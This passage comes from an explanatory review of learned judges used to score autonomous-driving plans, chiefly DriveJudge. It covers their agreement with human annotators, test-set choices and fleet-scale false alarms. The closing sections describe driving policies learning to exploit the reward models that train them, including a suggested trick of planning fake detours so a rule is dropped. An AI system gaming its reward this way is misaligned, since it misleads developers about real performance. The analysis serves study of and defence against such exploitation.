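The annotators never said which rules should apply, so the researchers inferred this from their verdicts. If the annotators judged a clip reasonable but it scored below a set threshold on a rule, the training label marked that rule as questionable. Otherwise, the label kept the rule. The researchers chose the thresholds that best reproduced the verdicts, but even with these inferred labels, the score agreed with only 93.8% of the verdicts.

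Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from bad driving that the rules can't detect. One clip that annotators called unreasonable shows a car running a red light, but DriveJudge has no rule for traffic lights. The inferred labels can also be wrong. If the software misplaces a nearby car and reports a collision in a reasonable clip, the label trains the VLM to ignore the collision rule. The VLM is instructed that collisions always matter, but the formula doesn't enforce this.

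In a second training stage, the VLM tried several sets of rules for each pair of paths and received a reward when the resulting scores matched the preferred choice. This raised the smaller version's accuracy on preference pairs from 58.8% to 80.6%. As with DriveCritic, reinforcement learning without the first stage barely helped.

### How well DriveJudge matches people

Sun and colleagues tested DriveJudge on 1,083 windows. Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable clip scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one. An AUC of 50 is no better than guessing.

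| Judge | AUC | Accuracy with a cutoff of 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DriveJudge, larger version | 78.9 | 80.9% |
| Classifier without a VLM | 58.4 | 77.0% |
| EPDMS | 57.7 | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.1, untuned | 56.6 | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.4, untuned | 48.6 | 76.7% |

Approving every clip would be just as accurate as GPT-5.4, because 76.7% of the test clips were reasonable. DriveJudge's best accuracy was 84.0%, with a cutoff of 0.9.

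The comparison with EPDMS is also one-sided, because the researchers chose clips in which human driving had scored badly on its rules. A better test of DriveJudge's design is to compare it with a VLM trained to give a score directly, without the rules. That VLM reached an AUC of 68.7, while the smaller version of DriveJudge reached 78.0, so combining the VLM with the rules seems to help. Newer general models have appeared since GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, and these results don't show how well they would do.

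*WaymoQA* (2025) tested general models with questions about driving scenes. GPT 5.2 scored 72.6 on video, compared with 96.5 for human experts. Answering these questions is different from judging driving, but a model that misunderstands the scene will struggle to judge what the car did.

DriveJudge chose the preferred path in 82.8% of preference pairs, against 76.3% for DriveCritic. This comparison uses a reduced test set of 862 pairs, and the way the set was reduced may favour DriveJudge.

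Sun and colleagues removed 304 pairs as ambiguous, including choices between creeping forward and standing still. But 304 is also exactly the number of progress-only pairs in which the annotator preferred the human driver's slower path. If those are the removed pairs, the annotator preferred the human path in 608 of the remaining 862, or 70.5%. That matches the reported accuracy of displacement error, which always ranks the human path higher. EPDMS matched the annotator's choice in roughly 485 pairs both before and after the removal, so it must have been wrong about nearly all the removed pairs, which also fits this explanation.

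DriveJudge would probably have done poorly on these pairs too. Both paths score perfectly on everything except progress, so the slower path can score higher only if the VLM applies the progress rule to one path and not the other. The full test set would therefore be a better test of whether DriveJudge recognises well-timed caution.

The two papers also differ on who wrote the labels. Sun and colleagues say GPT-4 labelled the pairs and people verified them, while Song and colleagues say their main author labelled the entire test set. Song and colleagues are more likely to be right because they made the dataset. If so, the test measures agreement with one person.

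### How often people correct a model's labels

Annotators can save time by correcting a model's labels instead of writing their own. In *X-World 1.6* (2026), five annotators took two days to label 150 generated driving videos from scratch, but one day when they corrected a VLM's labels. They were looking for visual errors, so the saving could differ for judgements about driving.

In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often experts accepted a model's driving annotations. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked alternatives to the driver's action as safe, suboptimal or unsafe, and experts agreed with 76.1% of these annotations before making corrections. They agreed with 84.7% of the annotations explaining the driver's actual decision, but Gemini had been given the driver's future path when it wrote those.

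Experts therefore disagreed with nearly a quarter of the annotations that most resembled judgements of driving. The true error rate could be higher, because reviewers who see a plausible label first may accept it without noticing a mistake. A developer could check for this by having some experts label the same scenes without seeing the model's answers.

More labels from the same VLM won't correct a consistent bias, just as more human labels won't correct a mistake that all the raters share. If the VLM labels hesitant driving as cautious, a reward model trained on those labels will learn to favour hesitation.

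### From test clips to a whole fleet

Even an accurate judge can raise many false alarms in ordinary driving, where faults are rare. Suppose a judge catches 80% of bad clips and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. On DriveJudge's test set, where 23.3% of clips are bad, about 71% of the flagged clips would be bad. But among a million ordinary clips with 1,000 bad ones, the judge would flag 800 bad clips and 99,900 good ones. People would have to check about 126 flagged clips to find each bad one, compared with about 1,000 if they chose clips at random. The number of flags would also greatly exaggerate how often the car drives badly.

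A better judge may also make little difference to which planner looks best. Sun and colleagues used DriveJudge to score eight planners on a standard benchmark. Every score was about 0.06 to 0.07 higher than under EPDMS, but only third and fourth place switched. The researchers conclude that EPDMS underestimates modern planners. That may be true, but ignoring a penalty rule can never lower a score, so DriveJudge's design probably explains part of the increase.

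All three judges also evaluate only a few seconds of driving. DriveCritic doesn't use information about how the scene changes, so it can misinterpret a changing traffic light. DriveJudge can't detect a poor route or a build-up of small hesitations in a two-second window, however many windows it scores.

Some benchmarks cover several minutes of driving, but they score it with fixed rules. *BLUE* (2026) describes one called Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of one to two kilometres, or about two to four minutes at 30 km/h. Its score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. Two penalties of 0.7 would cut the score for a completed route to 0.49, but forty unnecessary pauses would not lower it if none counted as an infraction. Adding a learned judge would require labels for whole routes, and it is hard to get people to watch and remember long drives.

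### Policies that learn to please the judge

Using a judge to train a policy is riskier than using it to grade one. Training favours behaviour that scores well, including behaviour the judge overrates. If 16 plans are equally good and the judge's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring plan will be overrated by about 1.8 points on average. Training repeats this selection thousands of times and can move the policy toward kinds of driving that were missing from the judge's own training data.

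Gen-Drive may have had this problem. Huang and colleagues trained their planner against the reward model for different numbers of steps, then measured its driving separately. Higher is better in every column.

| Training steps | Overall score | Collision score | Progress score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.844 | 0.935 | 0.846 |
| 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.957 | 0.899 |
| 1,500 | 0.846 | 0.932 | 0.843 |
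| 2,000 | 0.812 | 0.921 | 0.835 |

After 2,000 training steps, the planner did worse than the original planner did when the same reward model chose among its plans, even though training included a term that kept plans close to recorded driving. The researchers suggest that the planner learned to exploit the reward model. But they don't report whether the reward kept rising as the driving got worse, so unstable training could also explain the decline. Their main result uses 1,000 steps, and they compared step counts on the same benchmark, so that result may be slightly optimistic.

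A judge can also pass on faults in the score it was trained to predict. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLM on labels from fixed rules and from a larger VLM. When they used its predicted rule-based score to train a driving policy, the closed-loop driving score rose from 40.2 to 51.4, but comfort fell from 42.9 to 19.2. Training on the rules themselves raised the driving score to 55.0 and lowered comfort to 14.8, so the judge's prediction errors can't be the main reason for the rougher driving. The comfort rule gave nearly every path in the judge's training data full marks, so it may have barely discouraged rough driving. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes a broader version of this problem, in which combining safety, comfort and other goals into one reward biases what a policy learns.

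A policy that trains directly on the Rater Feedback Score, as Poutine did, can exploit loopholes in it. The score has no checks between 3 and 5 seconds, and *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the policy can also aim for whichever highly rated path is easiest to match. During training, the researchers therefore check the position every second and replace the highest score from the rated paths with a weighted sum, whose weights depend only on the human ratings. They still test with the original score so they can compare their results with other systems'.

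Sun and colleagues have tested DriveJudge only open-loop and suggest using it as a reward in future work. A policy trained on that reward might find new loopholes. The VLM receives the planned path before it selects the rules, so the policy could learn to plan paths that look like justified detours, which would lead the VLM to drop the lane-keeping rule.

One safeguard is to test the policy with judgements not used in its training reward. *VL-DPO* (2026) uses a VLM to select paths for fine-tuning, then tests the model against Waymo's human ratings. A developer can also ask people to rate the policy's highest-scoring clips after each round of training. If the judge's scores keep rising but people's ratings don't, the developer should stop training and collect new labels.
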